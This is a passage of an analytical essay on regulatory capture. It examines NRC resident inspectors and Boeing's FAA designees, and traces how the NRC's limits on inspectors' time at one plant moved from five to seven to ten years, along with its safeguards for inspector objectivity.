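# Do resident overseers come to side with their hosts? Nuclear inspectors, Boeing's FAA designees and evaluators inside AI companies

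## What resident inspectors and company designees do, and what capture means

Some of the people who oversee dangerous industries work every day inside the organisation they watch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own inspectors, called resident inspectors, permanently based at every nuclear power plant in the country. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, hands part of that work to designees, private people or companies it authorises to make findings or issue approvals on its behalf. Boeing's designees are Boeing employees.

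Both arrangements bring the overseer close to the work, because an occasional visitor depends heavily on what the host chooses to show. Someone who is there all week can learn which pump keeps failing and which supervisor cuts corners. Before the NRC had resident inspectors, its inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices and spent about 25 percent of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors. They spent the rest preparing inspections and evaluating them afterwards.

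An overseer who is at the plant all week also gets to know the staff, and may start to see the plant's problems the way they do. The relationships that put an overseer's judgement at risk may also help the overseer get information, as the law professor James Kwak points out in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He cites work by a fellow contributor, McCarty, on how an agency may learn more from a firm when the two want similar things. Keeping overseers at a distance to protect their judgement therefore also leaves them knowing less.

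### The two jobs

The resident inspector programme began in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. In their daily work, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, ask workers whether they have safety concerns, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded, according to a public NRC backgrounder. Each plant has at least two residents, and the agency had about 150 in 2022. The agency kept the minimum of two when it changed its inspection programme in 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates*.

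Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a plant must give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of its own employees, once they have passed the site's identification, security and radiation controls. The plant also provides the office, and the Commission supplies the furniture and telephones. The version of the rule on FindLaw gives 250 square feet as a guide for the office, and an older version from the NRC adds that the room must give the inspector "both visual and acoustic privacy".

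Residents report to the NRC's regional offices. A branch in the region manages the residents at a few sites, according to the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*. One branch in Region I, for example, covers Nine Mile Point, FitzPatrick and Ginna. A resident who finds a significant safety problem tells the plant's operators and NRC management, and the agency then considers whether to take enforcement action.

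Resident inspectors have a good deal of discretion. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter in force since July 2026, they inspect only small samples of a plant's activities, which they choose by their judgement of risk rather than at random. With some exceptions, only findings more serious than "minor" go into inspection reports. The plant deals with minor ones through its own corrective programme, and neither the inspectors nor their regional managers track them. Sympathy for the host could therefore influence at least two decisions almost unnoticed: where to look and whether a fault is minor.

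A designee checks a manufacturer's work against the FAA's safety rules while being paid by that manufacturer, which is about as close as an overseer can be to a host company. Boeing's designees work in a company unit under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). In 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a House panel that the agency had delegated some aspects of the plane's approval to a company designee, with government officials "directly involved" in the review. "This is not self-certification," he said, in testimony covered by Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing's Max Jet review to company*. He explained that the agency weighs many variables before dividing the work between the designee and the government, and argued that the programme lets the FAA make the most of its resources and technical expertise.

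### What counts as capture

People have long worried that overseers come to side with those they oversee. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads would be useful to them and would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it doesn't prove capture, because it records a prediction by a lawyer with a stake in the matter rather than what the commission did.

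Their own definition is demanding. Regulation is captured, in their sense, when the industry by its own "intent and action" consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Anyone who alleges this should do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry.
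3. Show that the industry worked for that shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

It isn't enough that the industry benefited, or that it had a motive. Plenty of people have a motive for murder.

Carpenter and Moss have laws and whole agencies in mind. Applied to a single overseer, capture means a steady tendency to serve the interests of the overseen instead of the public. One lenient decision isn't enough, because it may be an honest judgement call. This definition is broader than Carpenter and Moss's, which requires deliberate effort by the firm. It includes an inspector who regularly goes easy on a plant's crew because he has grown fond of them, even if nobody at the plant planned it. The difference hardly matters for someone deciding how to post inspectors, because an unreported fault is just as dangerous either way.

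Two of their other distinctions apply well to resident inspectors. "Corrosive" capture makes rules or enforcement weaker than they should be, as a lenient resident would. "Weak" capture does damage but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, so a plant with a somewhat captured resident may well be safer than one with no resident.

Material capture works through rewards. A firm can bribe an official, an agency can depend on the firms it regulates for its budget, or an inspector can hope for a better-paid job with the host. Kwak writes about cultural capture, which works through shared identity, respect and friendship and needs no reward. The two often occur together. Kwak notes that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. The prospect of such a job is a material temptation, but even officials who would never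 take one have friends and former colleagues among the lobbyists.

These two kinds of capture need different remedies, though. Kwak observes that a regulator who sides with a firm out of self-interest would switch sides for a better offer. A regulator who has come to identify with the firm may not know where their opinion came from, and a ban on gifts won't change it.

### Kwak's three routes

One route is shared identity: people trust those they count as their own kind. Kwak cites experiments in which even arbitrary groupings produced this trust, and a study by Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier of trainee officers in the Swiss army, who trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of others. He also gives a small example from bank oversight. Large banks usually have a team of examiners from their main regulator on site. In 2010, when staff from the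 new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a major financial institution, an executive from another office mistook an examiner from the bank's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The examiner replied, "No, I'm one of you." A nuclear resident may feel something similar from the first day, because the NRC recruits some of its inspectors from the nuclear industry.

A host's higher status can also lead to capture. Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave players a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars", in effect at random. In a bargaining game afterwards, the other players offered the stars more money. Before the 2008 crisis, banks had high status, with enormous salaries and Nobel laureates who supported the theory of efficient markets. Kwak's example is the proposal that banks use statistical models of possible losses to calculate how much capital they needed.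 Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory that was backed by famous economists but untested in practice.

Personal relationships also make it harder to do something that hurts a person one will see again tomorrow. At the federal office that inspected offshore oil platforms from Lake Charles, Louisiana, one employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on those same platforms. The employee said they had grown up in the same towns as the oil workers, and some had been friends with them all their lives. Kwak also cites a study of supermarket cashiers by Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti. A cashier's productivity depended on that of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but not when their shifts seldom overlapped and they would rarely be watching her again.

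Residence creates exactly those conditions, so a permanent desk at the plant probably increases the risk of capture by this route more than by the others. An inspector can share the host's background and respect the host before arriving. Moving the inspector to another plant would break up the friendships but would not change the shared background or the respect.

The experiments Kwak describes show that slight ties can shift people's choices in games played for small sums, but none of them follows an inspector through years at one site. He accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a regulatory outcome. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) repeats the concession, on the grounds that regulatory decisions have too many causes at once. For his own main case, the deregulation of American finance, he offers a rival explanation, that officials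 sincerely believed free markets were good for the public. He replies to doubters that a system which guards only against bribery is open to every other kind of influence. That is a decent reason for taking precautions, but it is not evidence of how often inspectors come to side with their hosts.

### Failures that look like capture

When something goes wrong under an overseer's nose, capture is the explanation that comes to mind first. There are at least three others.

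An overseer may fail to act simply because nobody told it about a problem. The 737 MAX had a fault in an alert that should have warned pilots when two sensors disagreed. Boeing knew of the fault for nearly a year before the first crash, but the FAA learned of it only afterwards. "I am not happy with 13-month gap," Elwell told the House panel. The FAA later rated the fault as low risk, so it does not explain the crashes.

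Perhaps the overseer lacked the skill to understand what they saw. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, by the monitoring group EFMR, quotes a 1997 report by Congress's auditors in which several current and former NRC inspectors admitted that they could not easily tell a safe plant from an unsafe one. Such inspectors will pass some unsafe plants even if they have no fondness for the people who run them.

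Or perhaps the overseer saw the danger and reported it, but someone higher up overruled them. Kwak gives the example of the economist Raghuram Rajan, who told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference in 2005 that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and the Fed's policy did not change. Rajan wasn't a bank examiner, but the pattern would be the same if people with the power to act ignored an examiner's warning.

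To tell these apart from capture, an investigator would start with documents and dates to see whether the crucial fact ever reached the overseer. If it didn't, capture is a poor explanation, unless the overseer had good reason to ask and chose not to. If it did, the next question is whether a competent outsider would have spotted the danger. A back-check, meaning a second, independent inspection of the same thing, can settle that. If an equally trained inspector with no ties to the plant also misses the fault, the problem lies in the training or the method. If that inspector catches what the resident let pass, capture is possible, but so is overwork.

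The direction of an inspector's mistakes can help distinguish capture from fatigue or lack of skill. Tired or unskilled inspectors should make mistakes in both directions, and will sometimes write up a harmless fault. A captured inspector's mistakes favour the host, and they should favour a familiar host more than an unfamiliar one. Overruling an inspector tends to leave a written record, and the NRC's "differing views program" for its staff is one place to look for it. If the record shows that the inspector objected, the suspicion of capture moves up to whoever set the objection aside.

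A count of findings is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks. Findings at a plant may fall because the resident has become more lenient, because the plant has become safer, or because the agency has changed what it counts. The NRC expects its 2026 changes to produce "fewer findings categorized as very low safety significance", so a national drop after those changes would not by itself show that residents had become more lenient.

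Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, regrets that there are still no agreed warning signs of capture, and suggests using the laws Congress has passed as a measure of the public interest. That measure works better for a plant inspector than for most regulators, because a plant either meets its written requirements or doesn't.

In practice these failures overlap. Kwak quotes the law professor Nicholas Bagley on agencies that act in good faith but depend on firms for information and cannot review it sceptically. Kwak adds that the harder an issue is to judge on its merits, the more people rely on those they trust and admire. Lack of skill can therefore look like capture and also lead to it, so technical training partly protects against both.

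### Four features for comparing overseers

It matters who employs an overseer because the employer controls pay and promotion. The NRC pays its resident inspectors, and the manufacturer pays its designees.

The length of an overseer's stay mostly affects how friendly they become with the host's staff. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one site, and in September 2025 the Commission raised that limit from seven years to ten (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). A designee at Boeing is a company employee and has no fixed-length posting.

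The harm capture would do depends on what the overseer is allowed to order or publish. A captured resident inspector withholds a warning that others might have acted on, but a captured designee can do harm more directly by approving a part that should not fly.

Finally, an inspector's usefulness depends on who acts on the report. Even an incorruptible inspector is of little use if the regional office files the findings and does nothing about them. A competent reviewer may also make up for a mediocre inspector.

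Kwak's theory of capture describes a regulator who arrives with one loyalty and slowly picks up another. That fits resident inspectors better than Boeing's designees, who were company employees from the start. The psychology Kwak draws on still applies to designees. People belong to several groups at once and tend to act on whichever membership is most on their mind at the moment, and a designee is both a Boeing engineer and a representative of the FAA. But for designees, the question is how the government role could ever outweigh the company one. Limiting their time at one site would not help much, because a designee who moved to another Boeing factory would have new colleagues but the same employer.

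## The case for moving inspectors on: how the NRC guards objectivity

Since its resident inspector programme began, the NRC has limited how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Before the first permanent residents arrived, NRC staff warned that posting inspectors at a plant full-time put their objectivity at greater risk than any other arrangement the staff had considered.

### How the programme began

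In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a trial by stationing two inspectors near reactors instead of in a regional office and giving them two sites each. The trial ended in October 1976, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014). The inspectors spent more time at their plants and got to know them better, and the evaluators saw no clear sign that either had lost objectivity. This is weak evidence, because the trial covered only two people for little more than two years.

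Volgenau (1977), who ran the NRC's inspection office, then gave the agency's commissioners five options in *NRC Inspection Alternatives*. They ranged from having inspectors continue to travel from the regions to keeping an inspector in every control room day and night. He recommended a middle course, with at least one full-time inspector at each site. His staff estimated that by 1981 this would raise inspectors' time on site from about 175,000 hours a year to 375,000, and the yearly cost from $43 million to $55 million.

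They also rated it the worst of the five for objectivity. A more expensive plan, with inspectors on site around the clock, rated better because each plant would need several inspectors, who could keep one another company. But the staff doubted that there was enough to inspect at night, or that good people would stay in such a dull job.

President Carter asked for resident inspectors in April 1977, and the NRC's commissioners approved the plan in June. A House committee called some loss of objectivity "a natural outgrowth" of frequent contact with the plant's staff, but said it was not questioning any inspector's character. It asked for a progress report, which Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980) supplied in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*. They counted 18 residents in place at the end of 1978.

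The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led the NRC to speed up what had been a gradual programme. That July the commissioners approved at least two residents at most sites, and by 1981, according to Lochbaum, every operating plant had them.

The second inspector was there mainly to watch more of the plant's work directly, but Greher and colleagues thought that a colleague on site might also be the best protection against losing objectivity. The NRC had trouble finding enough people. It had meant to send mature inspectors who already knew the agency, but most of the new junior residents were recruits from power companies or the Navy, and they did some of their NRC training at the plant. A senior resident's only colleague might therefore have known the industry for longer than they had known the NRC.

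### What the agency feared

The NRC defines objectivity in Chapter 0102 of its inspection manual, which became *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* in March 2025. Inspectors are objective to the extent that they carry out the agency's programmes, deal with the public and conduct their relationships "in an unbiased manner, free from both partiality and antagonism toward a licensee". The licensee here is the company that holds the NRC licence to run the plant. Evidence of objectivity is to come from "patterns of the inspector's or examiner's actions".

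Under this definition an inspector with a grudge against a plant fails as surely as one who is too fond of it.

Volgenau's staff expected trouble because a resident would work with the plant's employees every day, might get drawn into the company's own decisions, and might find no professional or social equals except among those employees. Greher and colleagues attributed the danger to frequent contact with the company and isolation from the NRC. Many plants stood in thinly populated areas where the power company might be the main employer, so an inspector had few places outside the company to find friends in the same line of work. Supervisors listened on the telephone for residents who had started to say "my licensee".

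*Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites*, a report by Congress's auditors, suggests that an inspector who has spent enough time at a plant may also begin to defend it against outsiders, because a question about the plant can sound like a question about the inspector's own judgement. This can happen without friendship. Unlike a newcomer, an inspector who has approved the same pump for four years has a reason to keep believing that it is fine.

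This is a large part of the case for rotation. A replacement has no friends at the plant and no past approvals there to defend. A fixed limit on inspectors' time at a plant also works without anyone having to identify which of them have come to side with it, which matters if, as Kwak argues, people who identify with a firm may not know where their opinions came from. Because the limit applies to everyone, the NRC can move an inspector without accusing him of anything. That fits the House committee's view that the problem lay in the situation, not in anyone's character.

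A few years later, Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), added another argument. *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) argued that moving periodically makes inspectors more objective by giving them more varied experience. An inspector who has already worked at two plants can tell when a third is doing something odd. The title shows that the auditors also had serious doubts about forcing inspectors to move.

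### The safeguards and what each is for

The NRC limits how long residents stay at a site to guard against attachments that grow over time. In 1980 they could expect to spend three to five years there, because the NRC thought a loss of objectivity "more probable in longer assignments". The limit is now ten years. The NRC has moved it from Chapter 0102, where it appeared with the definition of objectivity, to the chapter on its reactor inspection programme, which allows exceptions.

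The rules on social contact are meant to keep inspectors from befriending plant staff outside work. In 1980 the code of conduct barred inspectors from company-sponsored social events and from sharing a car to work with company staff. According to the 1979 audit, an inspector also had to be careful about which clubs his wife joined and who his children's best friends were. The NRC's 2022 backgrounder says only that the agency discourages residents from social activities with plant employees.

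If isolation is one of the two causes of lost objectivity, these rules make that cause worse by cutting inspectors' families off from most of their neighbours. The auditors recognised this and still thought a strict code necessary, though they expected it to make residents harder to recruit and keep. The NRC tried to offset the isolation with the second inspector, regular meetings of residents and near-daily calls from the regional office.

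An inspector may also know people at the plant before starting work there, so residents must tell their managers about any existing relationship with plant staff or contractors. In 1980 the NRC also refused to post anyone to a plant whose operator had recently employed them. Rotation does little about such ties, and could even create the problem by sending an inspector to a plant where an old colleague now works.

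Supervision is meant to catch losses of objectivity that the other rules miss. Under the March 2025 version of Chapter 0102, a resident's manager should contact the site several times a week, watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and assess the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. On visits, the manager tours the plant and compares what they see with the resident's reports. The chapter lists questions to ask, including whether the inspector checks the company's information independently and gives a balanced account of the plant's performance. If a pattern suggests that an inspector has lost objectivity, regional management must act immediately.

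That is a sensible way to look for capture, but it depends on managers being on site, and the NRC now expects them to visit less often. Under the 2005 version of the same chapter, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities*, a resident's manager was supposed to visit one of his or her sites every month. The 2025 version reduces this to once a quarter.

Managers must also ask the plant's leaders how they get on with the inspectors and whether they have clashed over findings. This is a good way to learn if an inspector is unfair to the plant, but a poor way to learn if one is too lenient, since the plant has no reason to complain about leniency.

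The last safeguard is time at other plants. Inspectors who see only one plant may come to take its habits as normal, even if they don't grow fond of anyone there. Chapter 0102 requires every resident at a reactor to spend at least one week each calendar year inspecting another site, either by joining a team inspection or by visiting a site for which they are the backup. The requirement goes back at least to the chapter's 2005 version.

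The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which took effect in June 2026, contains a rule similar to the one for reactors, but it covers only residents at the most tightly guarded class of nuclear fuel facility. Like reactor residents, they must spend a week a year elsewhere, and a supervisor may let them spend it at a reactor.

In a week at another plant, an inspector may notice a quieter control room or a maintenance crew that keeps better records. But a week is too short to loosen ties to the home plant, where the inspector will be back at work the following Monday.

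### How the NRC measures objectivity

The agency grades its reactor inspection programme each year with a set of indicators coloured green, yellow or red. One, "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", counts the weeks residents spend at other sites. Under the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics and Data Trending* (2023), the indicator is green if no more than three resident positions miss their week, yellow at four or five, and red at six or more. A position passes automatically in any year a new resident arrives.

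The indicator was red for 2025. Aird, who heads the NRC branch responsible for the assessment, attributes this to the government shutdown in the last quarter of the year (*Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, 2026). Aird does not regard the rating as a sign of decline and expects it to return to green in 2026.

The explanation is plausible. The shutdown also affected the indicators for completing routine inspections and issuing reports on time, and both turned red. A resident who had planned the week away for October or November could easily have lost it. The explanation also fits the 2024 results, when 16 of the 17 indicators were green and the exception concerned staffing at the sites (Aird, 2025). Six missed weeks across the whole country are enough to turn the objectivity indicator red.

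For the same reasons, the red rating is not evidence that residents became more lenient in 2025. The green rating for 2024 was not evidence that they were objective either, because the indicator only records whether an inspector went somewhere else for a week. A resident who makes the trip passes even if they overlook every fault at the home plant, and a careful resident who stays to follow up a safety problem fails.

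A second indicator, for managers' annual reviews of objectivity and performance, has the same weakness. It counts only the reviews that managers failed to carry out, so what managers concluded in the others doesn't affect the score. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics* (2017) included a third indicator, for objectivity "through Rotation Policy", which turned red if even one inspector overstayed the tour limit without an extension. It was gone from the 2023 list. That indicator also measured compliance with a rule, but the rule limited the length of exposure, which had worried the agency from the start.

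Measuring inspectors' judgement would require back-checks, and the NRC once came close to running them. Early in the programme, a headquarters team tested the agency's methods by carrying out one inspection in each of the five regions. The team followed the regional inspectors' procedure but took a larger sample, then compared its results with theirs.

The team checked whether the regional inspectors were sampling enough and found that they were, for the procedure it tested. The team was also supposed to judge inspectors' objectivity, but Greher and colleagues reported in 1980 that it had not yet tried to do so directly. Three years later, GAO found that the NRC still had only limited means of measuring objectivity.

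The NRC can show that it has taken precautions, but it cannot tell from its two indicators whether those precautions work. In 2025 the agency's staff assured the commissioners that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity among residents who stayed longer. That assurance rests mostly on managers' judgement, because neither indicator would detect such a loss.

### What rotation leaves untouched

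An inspector who hopes for a better-paid job in the nuclear industry will still hope for one after a transfer, and the next site may have another possible employer. Volgenau's staff recognised that this ambition was a separate problem. Their list of precautions began with making the inspector's career satisfying enough, "professionally and financially", to reduce the temptation, and ended with routine transfer.

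Owning shares in a nuclear company creates a similar conflict, and a separate NRC rule bars certain employees from doing so. In spring 2025, the agency's internal watchdog reported that 11 employees had admitted to owning forbidden securities (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). In the cases it had finished investigating, it found no evidence that the employees had worked substantially on matters involving those companies.

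Rotation can also move an inspector without changing the host. The same report covers a complaint about an inspector who completed a tour at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its operator, and then became a resident at the plant next door, which belonged to the same company. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the posting broke no rule. Under guidance from 2024, managers may even send someone back to the same plant for another tour after weighing factors such as how far its senior leadership has changed. A change of leadership ends some of the inspector's old relationships at the plant, but it doesn't address loyalty to the company or the inspector's stake in past approvals. The 2026 rules for fuel facilities are stricter on this point, and allow a move to a neighbouring facility if the inspector will deal with a different licensee.

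Pressure can also come from inside the NRC. An inspector who finds a possible violation is expected to brief a supervisor, who can decide not to pursue it. In its report for the following six months, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) described a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings at nuclear plants. The investigators did not substantiate it, and found cases where the supervisor had come to agree with the inspector. One of the disputed findings had been issued only as an "observation", which the plant had still not resolved when the investigation ended, although the investigators saw no safety concern in it. The complaint is therefore not evidence of capture, but it does show how much depends on supervisors, who are supposed to notice when a resident inspector becomes too lenient but can also set aside the findings of a strict one.

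The watchdog's spring report contains a better-documented case at a more senior level. The NRC was running experiments on high-energy arc faults, violent electrical failures that can start fires in a plant. In August 2019 outside representatives of the nuclear industry met NRC managers privately and asked them to halt the tests. A senior manager ordered a stop the same day. The manager agreed with the representatives' objections to the test procedures, so this may have been an honest technical judgement. But the NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, and repeating the work cost about $377,000. Limits on how long resident inspectors stay at a plant would not have affected that manager.

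## The case for letting inspectors stay: from five years to seven to ten

The NRC spends money and loses experienced people when it makes inspectors move, so it has several times relaxed its limit on how long they can stay at one site. It raised the limit from three years to five in 1981 and dropped it in 1984. It restored the five-year limit in 1988, then raised it to seven years in 1998 and ten in 2025.

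People who favour longer stays usually accept that an inspector can get too close to a plant. They argue that this seldom happens and that managers have other ways to catch it, whereas forced moves reliably drive good inspectors out of the job.

### The 1983 audit

When GAO reviewed the policy in 1983, the NRC planned to move every resident at least once every five years. It had not yet forced anyone to move, because it feared that many would resign. Federal allowances did not cover the full cost of moving, and the NRC estimated that the average resident would lose about $7,700. The agency had asked Congress for authority to pay residents more, but the White House budget office objected to favouring them over other federal employees, and Congress left the proposal out of the final bill.

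The auditors had no forced rotations to study, so they looked at what happened when the programme began and the NRC told inspectors in its regional offices to move to the plants. In about a year, 17 percent of its reactor operations inspectors left, compared with 3.5 percent the year before. Most of those who left had been told they would be posted to a plant or had reason to expect it. Each replacement needed 18 to 24 months of training.

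This is decent evidence that inspectors will quit rather than move, though it may exaggerate the effect of rotation. The regional inspectors faced a new kind of job as well as a new town, while a resident moving to a second plant would already have chosen resident work. Many residents also moved by choice. Of the first 32, only nine were still at their original sites in 1983. Fourteen had voluntarily taken other NRC posts, six had resigned and three had retired.

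The auditors also worried about lost knowledge. Residents generally told them it took one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant. Some said that after a couple of years, they began to see patterns in the isolated faults they had noticed early on, which led them to deeper problems. This is probably the best argument for long stays. A replacement has no past approvals to defend, but also doesn't remember earlier faults, such as the same valve sticking two winters ago.

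GAO found little sign that residents were losing their objectivity, and the NRC had concluded that they generally had not. One case of misconduct in the audit involved a regional inspector who had accepted free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility employee. The NRC suspended the inspector for 30 days without pay and barred them from that utility's plant. Canada had kept two residents at each of its plants for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator said it had identified no potential cases of lost objectivity.

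All of this depends on what the regulators themselves had noticed. The NRC could barely measure objectivity, so it would have reported few cases of inspectors losing it, whether or not such cases were common.

GAO recommended that the NRC encourage moves without requiring them, and keep the power to transfer an individual inspector when it saw a need. In place of the fixed limit, the agency was to make more use of checks that some regional offices had already adopted:

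- giving each resident a new supervisor every three years
- having supervisors visit the plant monthly instead of quarterly
- sending residents to another plant for about two weeks from time to time

Most of the 21 residents the auditors interviewed liked the idea of temporary postings. One said that some inspections, such as those for cleanliness, are subjective, and that an inspector has to see other plants to know what counts as clean. GAO was therefore proposing that residents be allowed to stay longer in exchange for having outsiders look at their work more often.

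The NRC agreed, and in January 1984 it stopped setting a fixed length for tours. Four years later its managers made five years the desired maximum again. According to Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, they wanted to protect objectivity, give each plant a fresh look, and develop inspectors who could later bring their experience to the regional offices and headquarters. In his history of the programme, Callan mentions no inspector who became lenient while there was no limit.

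### The seven-year limit

Callan, the NRC's top staff official, wrote his paper because the commissioners had asked how to balance objectivity against experience. He reported that the agency had about 170 to 175 residents and was losing them faster every year.

| Fiscal year | Left the NRC | Moved to another NRC job | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 4 (2.3%) | 15 (8.7%) | 19 (11.0%) |
| 1995 | 8 (4.5%) | 16 (9.0%) | 24 (13.5%) |
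| 1996 | 8 (4.6%) | 19 (11.0%) | 27 (15.5%) |
| 1997 | 17 (9.7%) | 22 (12.6%) | 39 (22.3%) |

Only one of the 17 people who left the agency in 1997 was retiring. Ten of them were senior residents, more than had left in the previous three years combined. Recent advertisements for resident jobs had attracted almost no applicants from inside the NRC, so the agency often hired people who had never worked there. It sent many trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, and they had to finish qualifying on the job.

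Between April 1994 and November 1997, residents' average experience at their current site also fell, from 1.79 years to 1.36 for junior residents and from 2.33 years to 2.13 for senior residents.

These figures make it doubtful that the five-year limit was the main problem. They include people partway through a tour, so complete tours were probably about twice as long, roughly three years for juniors and four for seniors. Most residents left before reaching the limit. Raising it could help only with those who reached it or who left early because they knew a forced move was coming, and Callan does not estimate how many did either.

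The move to seven years began as a way to save money. In August 1997 the commissioners approved a budget that suspended the five-year rule for two years, which would save $1.75 million. A footnote suggested that the suspension could also serve as a pilot to test whether longer stays were appropriate. Callan's staff planned to phase in the suspension case by case and were still working out how to assess its effects. Callan wrote that the five-year policy appeared to have helped keep residents objective.

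According to the references in the NRC's current manual chapter on reactor inspection, the commissioners ruled on further staff recommendations in August 1998, and a memorandum to the regional administrators put the seven-year policy into effect the following month. That was about a year after the budget decision, hardly enough time to observe how a sixth or seventh year at a plant affected inspectors' judgement.

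The NRC also used pay to keep people in the programme. Residents earned more than other inspectors of the same grade and could keep the higher salary if managers later moved them to an office job. In February 1999 the commissioners raised the length of service required for this salary protection from four years to six.

### The ten-year limit

The NRC began to loosen the seven-year rule in 2024, when it introduced a process that let managers make exceptions. The factors they could weigh included some related to objectivity and others related to running the programme efficiently. Another chapter of the manual still set a flat limit of seven years.

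The NRC's Office of the Inspector General found the flat limit inconsistent with the version that allowed exceptions. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) warned that such guidance could weaken confidence in the regulator and contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC resolved this by deleting the flat limit and keeping the version with exceptions.

The commissioners had also asked the staff to find out how other agencies post their inspectors, and the NRC's *Benchmarking* gives the results. The Department of Energy has no tour limits for its representatives at nuclear facilities, and most stay at one site for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at that department's defence sites, has ten residents. It used to recommend tours of three to five years but didn't strictly enforce the limit, and dropped it in 2022. The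 Department of Agriculture sets no limit for its more than 6,500 food inspectors, though most move to other jobs in the department after four years. The staff concluded that no other agency was concerned about its employees' objectivity.

This shows that long postings are common in government, but not that they are harmless, because the staff reported what worried the agencies, not whether anyone had tested their inspectors. The nuclear comparisons are also imperfect, because the Energy Department's representatives work at their own department's facilities and the safety board monitors another part of the government. The food inspectors are a closer match for NRC residents because they work in private slaughterhouses and other plants.

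The comparison also weakens the argument that tour limits cause the shortage of inspectors. The Energy Department has no limits and still had to hire contractors because it could not fill all its posts. The safety board has had to advertise some resident jobs several times.

Still, the NRC was short of resident inspectors. Its staff counted 119 at 57 locations, well below the number in Callan's day, though some plants have closed since then. Even in 2025, after some improvement, seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed, according to Aird.

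The staff gave the commissioners several options and recommended the third, raising the limit from seven years to ten. Commissioner Hanson voted for it in June (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). He did not discuss objectivity, but wrote that residents live in the communities around their plants and that having to move at least every seven years made it harder to recruit and keep them. He also wanted the NRC to consider applicants with a background in the physical sciences, as well as engineers, as long as it kept its training standards.

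The Commission approved the ten-year limit on 16 September 2025 and adopted the wider applicant pool. It also told the staff to let residents work remotely full-time for up to three years after a tour ends, so that they would not have to move house at once. This may be the more promising idea, because a child can finish school in the same town while another inspector takes over at the plant. If the main hardship of rotation is the move, remote work reduces or at least delays it without adding to the inspector's time with the host.

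The Commission ordered a review of the new limit's effectiveness, but Safford's memorandum recording the decision requires only an assessment of its effects on recruitment and retention. The limit could therefore be judged effective even if longer tours made inspectors more lenient. The NRC already collects some of the staffing evidence it will need. Under its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024), departing residents can fill in an anonymous survey that lists not wanting to relocate out of the area among the possible reasons for leaving.

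The manual's chapter on reactor inspection now applies the ten-year limit to all resident assignments, and a resident promoted to senior resident at the same site still has the earlier years counted toward it. A regional administrator can extend a tour from winter or early spring into the summer, but any longer extension needs approval from the head of the NRC's reactor office. In June, the agency made the same change for residents at fuel facilities, according to its *Change Notice 26-028* (2026).

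Some older NRC documents still use the seven-year limit. Under the 2024 monitoring guidance, for example, regions are to count exceptions to a "7-year maximum tour length". The manual's August 2026 table of contents (NRC, 2026) dates the latest version of that guidance to February 2025, seven months before the Commission's decision.

### Fewer visiting inspectors

Residents may now stay longer, but fewer outside inspectors will visit their plants. A 2024 law required the NRC to find improvements to its inspection programme, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". In July 2025 the agency began asking inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of a typical number.

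In February 2026, King (2026) proposed larger changes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Together with the earlier revisions, they would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. King, who holds the post Callan once held, called this the most substantial change since the current system began in 2000. The routine programme took about 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, so that cut would leave roughly 1,250.

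King mainly argues that the plants have become safer. The yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that could have been steps towards a serious accident) fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Since 2020, sudden reactor shutdowns have been about half as frequent, on average, as in the system's first five years. Since 2015, inspectors have made about 70 percent fewer findings above the lowest level of significance than in the years before.

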